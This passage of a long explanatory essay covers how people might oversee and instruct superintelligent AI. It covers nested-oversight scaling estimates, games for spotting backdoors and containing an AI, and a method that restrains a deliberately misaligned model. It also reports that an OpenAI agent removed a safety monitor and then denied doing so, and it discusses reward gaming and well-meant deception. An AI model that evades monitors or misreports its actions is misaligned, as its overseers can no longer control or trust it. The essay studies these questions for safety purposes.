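- Below a certain level, a player can't play at all, so small gains in general ability make no difference. A toddler loses every game of chess, and so does a slightly brighter toddler.
- In the middle phase, the game rating rises in a straight line with the general rating. If the slope is 0.5, for example, 100 extra points of general ability add 50 points at the game.
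- Above a certain level, the player is already as good as anyone can be, as adults soon are at tic-tac-toe, and extra ability adds nothing.

Tests on a simple counting game roughly matched this pattern. Engels and colleagues then used four games that resemble oversight, and estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed if the final system were 400 general points above the first overseer. These figures use the best number of steps for each game:

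| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two AIs argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one player with a secret hostile role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden faulty behavior in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI contained in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest estimated success rate, at 51.7%, but that is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins. Estimated success generally falls further as the gap between overseer and system widens.

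The trends with general ability are more encouraging. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but not much better opponents. In Mafia, both roles' ratings rose with general ability, but the overseer's rose faster. Backdoor Code was the exception, since greater ability helped the opponent more.

These percentages are rough. Engels and colleagues ran only single matches between one overseer and one opponent, then calculated the results for chains from lines fitted to those matches. The lines assume that neither side ever reaches the third phase. The models were told to play a hostile role, and a truly hostile system may behave differently. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, which only partly reflects ability. The debate results also assume that the debaters oppose each other and don't cooperate against the judge.

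Even so, the estimates fall far short of the safety standards for other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues cite US nuclear reactors, where regulators require the chance of core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 per year. The comparison gets worse with repeated oversight. If each new generation of AI needs a new round, and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control after *k* rounds is (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance of failure in one round. With a 1% chance of failure per round, control is more likely than not to have been lost after 69 rounds, which would take 69 years at one round a year but less than six at one a month.

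### When does a chain help?

Adding steps to a chain makes each step smaller, which makes each overseer more likely to succeed. But every step has to succeed, so more steps also mean more chances to fail. Engels and colleagues give a formula for this trade-off. When both slopes are 1, it simplifies to:

overseer's rating advantage at each step = *A* − *D*/*n*

*D* is the general gap between the first overseer and the final system, and *n* is the number of steps. *A* is the number of points by which the task favors the overseer when both sides have the same general ability. The Elo formula turns the advantage into a chance of success at each step, and the product of these chances is the chance that the whole chain succeeds.

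With a general gap of 400 points, suppose first that the task favors the overseer by 400 points. The first overseer's match against the final system would then be even. Suppose next that the task favors neither side:

| Steps | Each step, task favors overseer | Whole chain | Each step, task favors neither | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 24% | 6% |
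| 4 | 85% | 52% | 36% | 2% |

When the task favors the overseer, splitting the gap in two is worth the extra risk, but splitting it in four instead of two is not. When the task favors neither side, every overseer is the weaker player, so each extra step only adds another match that the overseer will probably lose.

Chains of overseers therefore help only when the task favors the overseer by a large enough margin. At a 400-point gap, two steps beat one only if that margin is more than about 174 points. Designers of oversight might do better to look for tasks where checking is easy than to add more overseers.

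The formula also treats the steps as independent, but Engels and colleagues note that real steps may affect one another. If all the overseers come from the same developer and learned from similar data, they may share a blind spot, and a system that gets past one of them may get past them all. But a later overseer might notice a problem that an earlier one missed, which the formula doesn't allow for.

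### Limiting what a system does

An overseer who can't tell whether a plan is good may still recognize that it is risky. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) tested a simple overseer in a grid with pools of lava. The AI could find its way to a goal but had no information about the lava. At each move, it could act or ask for help. The overseer had no information about the goal and, when it intervened, picked a random move that avoided the lava. The AI learned when to ask, the overseer learned when to intervene, and together they reached the goal without touching lava. But the overseer could intervene only when the AI asked, so the method assumes a cooperative AI.

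A later method doesn't need the AI to cooperate. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Overman and Bayati have several weak overseers score each action that a stronger AI proposes, and compare those scores with their scores for a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. The more the scores differ, the bigger the penalty. The AI takes the action with the highest value of:

its own score for the action − λ × the penalty

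λ (lambda) sets how cautious the system is. Suppose the AI gives a bold plan 10 points, a modest one 6 and doing nothing 0, and the overseers assign penalties of 4, 1 and 0. The system picks the bold plan if λ is below 1.33, picks the modest one if λ is between 1.33 and 6, and does nothing if λ is above 6.

λ goes up after each harmful action and down slightly after each harmless one, so nobody has to know the right value in advance. If the designers will tolerate harm in 5% of actions, each harmful action raises λ 19 times as much as a harmless one lowers it, so λ stays level only when one action in 20 does harm. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm will be no higher than the target, even if someone chooses the AI's situations to cause trouble. In tests on software repairs and text adventure games, the rates of harm came close to the targets, and weaker overseers restrained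 a stronger model that was deliberately misaligned.

This method uses weak overseers to give a guarantee about a stronger system, which few methods do, but the guarantee holds only under three conditions. People have to notice the harm, because unnoticed harm leads λ to fall. The fallback has to be safe, and doing nothing isn't safe if the AI is in charge of a city's flood barriers during a storm. At least one overseer also has to score a dangerous action differently from the fallback, since otherwise the action's penalty is zero and no value of λ will stop it. The guarantee is also about averages, so it suits minor coding errors but not irreversible harm.

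### How much does present safety depend on oversight?

Laboratory games show the potential of oversight, but not its current effect. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that argument in October.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have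 vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

A model that cannot cause a catastrophe is safe for now, but that safety will not last if its successors can. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its argument. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

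Oversight may also be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening.

### From small gaps to large ones

Most successes so far involve modest gaps in ability. In Kenton and colleagues' work, the judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the model it judged ended up solving about 75%. The judge that could solve only an eighth of its problems faced a wider gap, but it was judging logic puzzles with definite answers. A superintelligence working on economic policy or new medicines would be further ahead of its overseers than either of those models was of its judge, and its work would be harder to check.

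The chain formula gives an idea of what might happen at larger gaps. Suppose both slopes are still 1 and the task still favors the overseer by 400 points:

| General gap | One step | Best chain | Number of steps in best chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 58% | 2 |
| 800 | 9% | 33% | 4 |
| 1,600 | 0.1% | 11% | 8 |

As the gap grows, the chain becomes more valuable relative to a single overseer, but its chance of success still falls, because doubling the gap squares that chance. The chain succeeds more often than not at a 400-point gap, so testing only that gap would miss the decline. If greater ability helped overseers more than their opponents, as it did in three of the four games, the decline would be slower and might reverse in the later steps. Forecasts for large gaps therefore depend heavily on slopes that researchers have measured only over a small range.

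We also can't tell from a straight line where it will end. If the overseer reaches its limit first, further gains in ability help only the opponent, and the chance of successful oversight may collapse after years of good results. Human overseers seem especially likely to reach a limit, because they improve with each generation of AI only through better tools, and many of those tools will be AI systems that also need oversight.

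But the gap between overseer and system stops mattering when the overseer can check the work perfectly, as with a sudoku or a step-by-step proof. Success on such tasks extrapolates to superintelligence because it depends on the rules of the task, not on the relative abilities of the two sides. There is no such reason to expect success to extrapolate when it depends on a judge's impression of two speeches, and the experiments with human judges show that style can easily change that impression.

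Researchers can study wider gaps today by weakening the overseer instead of waiting for a stronger system. Kenton and colleagues tried this and found that a weaker judge was fooled sooner, but that an extra round of debate made up for it. This is useful evidence, but the experimenters understand everything the present-day model does and can tell when the judge has been fooled. With a superintelligence, they might be fooled as well.

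## Could people give sensible instructions to a mind far beyond their own?

An overseer who could check a superintelligence's work perfectly would still have to decide what to ask for. People give instructions using the concepts they have, and those concepts may not fit a superintelligence's options. For example, a medieval lord might have ordered that nobody work the mill on a Sunday. Everyone would have understood the order, but it doesn't settle whether a power station should run at weekends.

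In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer asks whether human instructions would still make sense if AI were as far above people as people are above ants. Conitzer sets aside whether the AI would obey, assumes that each kind of alignment is technically possible, and asks whether anyone would be happy with the result.

People can't give examples of options they could never have thought of, so Conitzer imagines a scenario with humans as the superintelligence and ants in our place. The ants have somehow aligned the humans with their interests, and the humans write seven short memoirs. These humans have to do what the ants would want in terms of the ants' own concepts, which may not be what humans think is good for ants.

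### Seven memoirs

Two of the memoirs come from humans who follow set tasks. In one, they build bridges for their ant colony and spear anteaters but never study anything else, so they don't know what to do when a disease starts killing the ants. In the other, the humans are allowed to study in their free time, and they soon identify the cause as a fungus. But they still only build bridges and kill predators, and many colonies collapse. This may be because the ants trained them by demonstration, or banned any action based on a theory that ants can't understand.

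In another memoir, the ants rely on a reward, the satisfaction humans feel when they kill an anteater near a colony. So the humans breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them beside the ants and spear them. Some of the anteaters eat a lot of ants first. Writers on AI often describe systems that earn their reward in ways nobody wanted, but people could usually have foreseen those ways. The ants could not have foreseen anteater farms, and nobody can explain the farms to them afterwards. Conitzer thinks people might likewise never find out what had gone wrong.

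The ants could try to prevent such schemes by limiting what the humans do. In one memoir, the humans may only give the ants information, much as some researchers propose building an AI that only answers questions. The humans tell the ants where food and predators are, though some ants can't escape a predator even when they know where it is. The humans can't explain infectious disease to the ants, and the fungus kills the ants. In another memoir, the humans may act on what they know, but only in ways that ants would recognize. They can lead an infected ant away from the colony, but they can't make an antifungal drug. This slows the fungus but doesn't stop it.

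The ants could also protect a few concepts and leave everything else to the humans. In this memoir, the Ant Hill is sacred, so nobody may alter one or move it into space. The humans fill Mars with laboratories, start to intervene against meteorites and volcanic eruptions, and take over one planet after another to keep the ants safe. The ants don't know what a planet is. Conitzer questions devoting a whole universe to protecting one species on one planet. The ants might also have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different ant hills, but the rule prevents this. A protected concept might also not match anything real. Some people care about what happens to ghosts, for example, and it is unclear what an AI should do about that once it works out that there are no ghosts.

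In the last memoir, the humans try to infer what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that the ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, to watch other colonies develop faster. The narrator, a spaceship engineer, carries out the decision but knows that the Council was divided. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants that could understand it would be very different from real ants. If the Council gave up and maximized the ants' pleasure minus their pain instead, it would be following its own view of what is good for ants.

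These stories support two different conclusions. In four of them, the ants die of a disease, and "stop us from dying" would have been a sensible instruction. Those ants lose out because they restricted their helpers too much, and the ants with the anteater farms because they chose a bad reward. These cases show that it is hard to give a superior mind enough freedom to be useful but not enough to be dangerous. Only the Council's problem, and to some extent the sacred Ant Hill, suggests that instructions would stop meaning anything.

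### Learning preferences from behavior

The Council's method resembles a real approach to alignment, in which an AI starts out unsure what people want and learns it by watching them. Suppose a household robot thinks its owner is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and assumes that people choose the drink they prefer 80% of the time. After it sees the owner choose coffee twice, the probability that the owner prefers coffee is:

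0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 = 94%

The robot learns from the owner's choices because a tea drinker and a coffee drinker would behave differently. It would learn nothing if the tea had run out, since both would then choose coffee.

The Council has this problem with spaceships. Suppose one theory is that ants would love to travel near the speed of light and another is that they would hate it. Both theories predict that an ant will carry a crumb back to the nest. If the Council starts out thinking the theories are equally likely, it will still think so after watching a million ants carry crumbs. It could assume that ants that explore more would also enjoy space travel, but it can't test that assumption on ants. Bellot and colleagues found a similar limit on predicting an AI from its behavior.

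People's choices can also be a poor guide to what they want. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) warns that an AI that learned only from observed preferences could copy people's oversights instead of serving their interests. The paper recommends starting from principles most people accept. For example, if someone prefers A to B and B to C, the AI can infer that they prefer A to C without asking. This reduces the number of questions the AI has to ask, but it doesn't help with an option the person has never compared with anything.

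Sometimes people may have no preference for the AI to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that many decision theorists think a rational person can leave some options unranked. Someone may be unable to rank a career in music against one in medicine, and raising the musician's pay by $100 a year might not settle it. An AI that has to rank every option would then have to make up part of the ranking, probably most often for options that people can't understand.

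### Does alignment require solving philosophy?

Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete". The term comes from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class of problems if it belongs to the class and solving it would also solve every other problem in the class. On this view, people would have to resolve every sensible, well-posed problem in philosophy to align a superintelligence really well.

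One of those problems is whether moral realism is true, meaning whether there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligence might find them more reliably than people can, just as it might find more mathematical facts. It might also be inclined to act on them, either naturally or because developers had pushed it in that direction. People could then give it incomplete instructions and let it fill in the gaps.

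People might not like the result if an AI did what is morally right. Conitzer imagines a case where the right thing to do is to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of a certain kind of lizard. Anyone who objects to that wants the AI to serve human interests, and moral realism doesn't guarantee that it would.

If moral realism is false, there are no moral facts for a superintelligence to discover when its instructions don't cover a situation. Conitzer thinks harmful side effects of alignment would then be harder to avoid. The AI would have to fill the gaps from people's attitudes, which don't cover the new options either.

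Another question is whether an outsider can know what an experience is like. If the Council could learn everything about ants by studying their nervous systems, it might not need to ask them anything. Otherwise, it would have to find a way to get the missing information from the ants.

Conitzer says one could argue that alignment is philosophy-complete, but doesn't prove it. In computer science, proving that a problem is complete for a class requires showing that a solution to it would solve every other problem in the class. Conitzer shows only that a few philosophical problems affect alignment, which is a weaker claim. Some instructions also depend little on philosophy. People who disagree about moral realism can agree that they don't want to die of a fungus.

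Even if the claim is true, alignment need not be hopeless. Once computer scientists know that a problem is among the hardest of its kind, they usually stop looking for a fast, exact method and look for methods that work reasonably well. Conitzer hopes people could do the same with alignment, perhaps with help from advanced AI that is not yet superhuman, or by thinking for a long time first, if they can avoid a race to build superintelligence.

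### Are people really like the ants?

Conitzer doubts that so many talented researchers are simply confused, and considers what they might say in defense of their work.

One reply is that the gap between a superintelligence and people may be much smaller than the gap between people and ants. Perhaps a superintelligence would understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one subject after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute to its decisions, with a lot of effort and help. The gap might be this small if human intelligence were close to a limit, but Conitzer finds that implausible because humans appeared so recently.

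A better reason to expect a small gap is that people can use language. Nobody can teach ants about infectious disease, but people keep learning from one another and might learn much more with AI as a teacher. *What Success Might Look Like*, an essay on an online forum, gives a fictional example. Alice runs a company whose superintelligent AI does research she can't follow. Her AI assistant, Bob, spends the night trying out explanations, measurements and demonstrations, including models that Bob can change while they talk. Alice never grasps the details, but she learns enough to make the important decisions.

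The essay also argues that Alice doesn't need to understand how the AI does things, as long as she knows what it does to the parts of the world she recognizes. Similarly, most people couldn't build a phone but can tell when theirs doesn't work. The essay describes a future to aim for and assumes people have solved various technical problems, so it doesn't show that anyone could build an assistant as honest as Bob.

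Conitzer agrees that people still have a lot to learn. But this reply works only if nothing important is permanently beyond human understanding, and Conitzer doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. Quantum physics may already be close to the limit, because people still have little intuitive understanding of it a century after physicists developed it.

Yet a doctor who knows nothing about the quantum behavior of atomic nuclei can sensibly ask for a clearer MRI scan. The ants could likewise have ordered the humans to keep all anteaters away from the colony, which would have ended the anteater farm scheme even though no ant understood what a farm was. The humans might have come up with a different scheme, but the ants could have objected to any harm they could notice. Instructions about effects fail when people can't notice the harm, or notice it too late to undo it.

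Another reply is that a limited but safe outcome might be good enough. The ants on the protected Earth miss most of what the universe has to offer, but they are much safer than real ants. Conitzer accepts that people might settle for something like this and asks only that they admit what they are giving up. The losses vary a lot between the memoirs. Missing out on space travel is easier to accept than dying of a disease the helpers could have cured. Everyone would also have to accept the same limits because, as Vinge argued, competition favors less restricted designs. A country with a question-answering AI might not hold out for long against a rival whose AI could act.

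Finally, alignment work may be meant for less extreme systems. Conitzer describes several kinds:

- An AI might be far ahead of people in speed, scale or engineering but behind them in other ways. It could still release an organism that kills everyone. Conitzer thinks this is more realistic than the idea that AI will soon reach a limit.
- An AI might imitate people very effectively without understanding much, and still outmaneuver them or gradually damage something essential to society.
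- An AI might not be superintelligent itself but be able to build a system that is. People would want it to refuse, or to build that system responsibly. Conitzer warns that it would probably know as little as we do about how things look to a superintelligence.
- An AI might be superior in every intellectual respect but have no idea what it is like to be human. Alignment would then mainly be a matter of giving it that information.

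Conitzer thinks that work on such systems is valuable and that some of them could threaten human existence before any superintelligence does. But Conitzer objects to treating success with them as a solution for superintelligence, and thinks the approaches that allow useful experiments today are generally the ones least likely to apply to a mind that far above ours. So the ant analogy supports the claim that alignment gets harder as the gap widens, but it doesn't show that alignment is impossible or that present methods will fail on the next systems developers build.

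### What people would want if they knew more

The best-known plan for an AI that does what the Council attempts comes from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which is much older than Conitzer's chapter. The paper begins with Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. He wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction without giving him what he wants. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better.

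Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and if they were more like the people they wish they were and had developed further together. It would act on those wishes where they agree.

A person's volition can depend as much on their wish to be better as on facts they lack. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he wants to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. He wishes to become someone who hates nobody, and that wish will grow stronger over the years. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition, because Fred would later be horrified by it.

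Yudkowsky describes three ways in which a volition can be hard to use:

- **Spread** means that the prediction is uncertain. For example, there may be a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow.
- **Muddle** means that the person's wishes conflict. Someone might not want a banana if they had one, but complain if they didn't.
- **Distance** means how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person now. Fred would immediately accept that he wants box B. Other volitions might take years of education to explain, and at the greatest distance they would be "blankly incomprehensible" to him.

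The Council's problem is one of distance. Yudkowsky first proposed that an AI should treat distant wishes more cautiously when they call for action than when they forbid it. If there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, that may not justify filling everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down safely or call a programmer. Yudkowsky soon became less sure that the AI should start with fixed rules about how strongly to act on different wishes, because such rules might make it harder to correct the programmers' mistakes.

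Yudkowsky also argues that people's wishes can apply to things they have never heard of. His example is Fred, a hunter-gatherer who doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is but still wouldn't want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips. Unlike ants, people can wish in general terms that their children will be safe or that nobody will deceive them. Such wishes rule out many futures, but they don't identify the best one.

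### Which extrapolation?

The main objection is that the answer may depend on how the AI extrapolates. Suppose two books each persuade every reader never to trust the other. If Fred reads one first, he will end up with different values than if he starts with the other. Both versions of Fred know everything in both books, so telling the AI to give Fred more knowledge doesn't determine which version it should listen to.

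Combining the wishes of different people raises the same problem. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The majority wins by 60 to 50 if the AI counts the minority's preference as five times as strong, but loses by 70 to 60 if the AI counts it as seven times as strong. People who disagree about the issue are also likely to disagree about how to measure strength.

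*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) develops the objection for a single person. It is easy to improve an AI's knowledge without changing its goals if those goals are written down in one place. But people's beliefs, habits and values are mixed together, so there is no separate list of values to hold fixed.

Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of patterns of light moving among tiny mirror-like machines. He can't explain its appeal, except to say that it is a bit like happiness and probably isn't conscious. Ordinary Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe says would be a terrible mistake. If ordinary Joe went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, he would come to agree. But brainwashing would also leave him agreeing with the result, so his future agreement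 doesn't show that the process is a good one.

Yudkowsky's definition gives people a say in the method, since it extrapolates their wishes in the way they would wish, but this leaves open which version of them the AI should ask. If it asks people as they are now, it relies on the confused views that the extrapolation was supposed to improve. If it asks their improved selves, it already needs a method for producing them. Yudkowsky admits that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final answers, each the best by its own standard, and is willing to accept any of them that leads to a nice place to live. This is sensible if all the answers are good, but people would need some other way to judge that. Yudkowsky considers letting a "Last Judge" approve or veto the outcome, but the judge would have to be someone from the present, and he expects even a good future to horrify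 people today, as the year 2000 would have horrified people in 1800.

Several recent papers reject the search for one final answer. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help it discover. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims for many people and institutions pursuing different goals, and doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint. This approach avoids choosing one extrapolation for everybody, but someone still has to decide what happens when the goals conflict.

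*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, proposes fixed requirements that no extrapolated wish could override. They include accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which are useful for almost any goal. An AI following Yudkowsky's plan would deceive people if it concluded that wiser people would approve of a well-meant deception, but the fixed requirements would still forbid it. These requirements have the advantage of not depending on predictions of anyone's distant wishes. But honesty is less useful when people can't understand the truth, as the humans found when they tried to explain the fungus.

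### Where instructions run out today

Developers already have to decide what a model should do when its instructions are incomplete. OpenAI's public Model Spec, revised in October 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

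The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

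OpenAI wants a model to consider what a user would think after reflection, but not to act as though the user had already reflected. According to passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases its users did not anticipate, but a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. If a user asks it to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but should not act as though they had already decided against sending it.

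In Fred's case, the model should tell him that the diamond is in box B and let him choose. Yudkowsky recommends much the same for people helping their friends, because people predict each other badly and are too ready to interfere. But he thinks a powerful genie needs different rules, because one that explained why a wish was deadly and then granted it anyway would be little better than a murderer. OpenAI partly addresses this with firm safety limits that users can't remove.

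The same approach applies to what a model infers from memories and earlier conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that such inferences may never override an explicit instruction from the same or a higher level of authority. When a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed. The Spec also requires models to let people correct them and shut them down.

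These rules suit systems whose choices people can understand. Even for those systems, Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The Spec also describes a goal that OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect", as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Constantin adds that a week earlier, the company had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

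In Yudkowsky's terms, OpenAI's approach works at short distance, and at medium distance if the user is willing to spend time learning. It doesn't solve the Council's problem, because asking for clarification is useless when the person can't understand any version of the question. It also doesn't settle whether there are moral facts, or how to combine the wishes of people who disagree about humanity's future.

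People may have to rely on an AI's simplified version of a question long before the question becomes impossible to explain. Suppose a superintelligence proposes a treatment that would prevent most diseases. It could describe the treatment as "a vaccine that lasts forever" or as "a permanent change to the immune systems of all your descendants". Both might be true, but many people might accept the treatment if they heard the first description and refuse it if they heard the second. If they couldn't understand a full description, the AI's choice of summary could decide what they told it to do. This could happen even if the AI always followed their instructions and never said anything false.

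## Can people still check what AI discovers?

People have to trust an AI's summary only when they can't check the facts themselves. Often they can, even if they could never have found the answer, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it.

The number 8,633 is the product of two primes. Someone could find them by dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each later prime in turn, and would succeed on the 24th attempt, with 89. Someone told that the answer is 89 × 97 can check it with one multiplication. If the two primes had ten digits each, the search could take more than 400 million divisions, but the check would still take one multiplication. Better methods shorten the search a great deal, but multiplying is still much easier.

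### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians can do something similar with machine-checked proofs. The author writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

An old trick "proves" that 2 = 1. It starts with two equal numbers, *a* and *b*, and correctly reaches the equation (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*). It then cancels (*a* − *b*) from both sides, which leaves *a* + *b* = *b*. Since *a* equals *b*, this means 2*b* = *b*, so 2 = 1. The mistake is dividing by *a* − *b*, which is zero. A tired reader might miss it, but the proof checker Lean accepts the cancellation only with a proof that *a* − *b* is not zero, and no such proof exists. Authors can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, as mvidmar explains in *The AI Architect*, but anyone can search the file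 for that word.

A proof-checking program like Lean doesn't have to be good at mathematics, so it can check a proof that no person could have found or would have the patience to read. But it establishes only that the theorem is true, and people may also want to understand why it is true and judge whether it matters.

### Is it the right theorem?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that it can. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to write it in the proof-checking language Lean and verify it. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words),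 which would take one person about 700 years to read without a break. Nobody has to read them to check the finished proof, because it doesn't depend on them.

Lean confirms that the proof establishes the statement in the file, but as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out, people still have to make sure that this statement is equivalent to the one they set out to prove. Even basic symbols can mislead them. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 when it works with the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because they don't include negative numbers.

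The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and OpenAI's agents solved the two in which a smooth outside force may push the fluid. By 2023, the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already proved that a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, blows up under a less smooth force. If the word "smooth" were missing from the Lean file, the proof would still pass, but it would not answer the prize question.

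The same issue came up in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This is a claim about a formula called the permanent. The permanent of a square table of numbers is the sum of all the products that can be made by multiplying one number from each row, with no two from the same column. The determinant is the same sum, except that half the products get a minus sign. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) uses the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, which has a permanent of 450 and a determinant of 0.

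A table with 20 rows has more than two quintillion such products. A standard shortcut computes the determinant in a few thousand steps, but nobody had found a similar one for the permanent. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that people can compute quickly using only additions and multiplications, and VNP includes both VP and the permanent. Proving that the two classes differ means proving that the permanent has no such shortcut.

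*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof consists of a 70-page paper, with Claude as its only author, and about 73,000 lines of Lean. A reader can skip most of those lines but has to check the main statement and the definitions behind it. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news article, warns that an assumption could be missing or a definition could have changed between the paper and the Lean file.

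It also describes a case where the definition matters. Anthropic's theorem covers every number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In some of these systems, 1 + 1 = 0, so adding and subtracting are the same, and the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to compute. The theorem needs a different formula there, and a reader has to check that the Lean statement uses one.

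### Knowing that it is true without knowing why

When Anthropic released its proof, no human mathematician had checked it. People could know the theorem was true before anyone outside the company had worked through the reasoning.

Even an expert may get little from reading an AI's proof. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University worked with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and several AI models on the Euler equations, and by August 22 they had a proof that Lean had verified. Quanta Magazine quotes Buckmaster calling the first AI-written proof "the most horrendous I have ever read". The two planned to write a more elegant version but released their work early after word of it reached OpenAI. Buckmaster described one of the three papers as "AI slop" and apologized for it.

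OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is easier to picture. A vortex spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti, and terms in the equations grow enormous but cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth. Mathematicians could recognize this idea quickly because both teams built on earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. They would probably take much longer to understand a proof that used nothing familiar.

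Judging a result's importance takes yet another kind of knowledge. Real fluids consist of molecules, so a blow-up in the equations has no immediate practical consequences. VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP (whether every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a quick method for finding them). Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that ordinary computers can manipulate strings of 0s and 1s in any way, which allows far more shortcuts than addition and multiplication alone. 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026) reports that the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade expects P versus NP to need new methods.

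Lean also doesn't check whether a proof is original. In October 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to ZURB, the person who runs the database of these problems looked into the claim, and within days it was clear that the model had found solutions other people had already published. Checking the proofs in Lean would not have revealed this, because a copied proof is as valid as a new one.

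### Papers whose authors may not understand them

Proofs like these may soon be cheap. Quanta Magazine reports an estimate that the Navier–Stokes run cost several million dollars. Genewein and colleagues consider it conservative to assume that the computing cost of a fixed task falls fourfold every year. At that rate, a $4 million run would cost about $1,000 in six years. The time people have to read the results will not grow nearly as fast.

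AI is already making it harder to check papers at STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important problems without understanding those problems or why anyone studies them. Such authors couldn't answer basic questions after a talk. The conference received about 800 papers in each of the last two years, and the organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The public list shows 1,665 papers. If each gets three reviews, each of the 99 committee members would have to write about 50, unless outside reviewers help.

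The committee adopted several new rules as an experiment:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- All authors must be human, give their names and take responsibility for the paper.
- Authors must post the paper publicly before the deadline.
- An author must appear in a video of 20 to 30 minutes that explains the result, the ideas behind the proof and why they matter.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI, but authors must disclose any substantial use.

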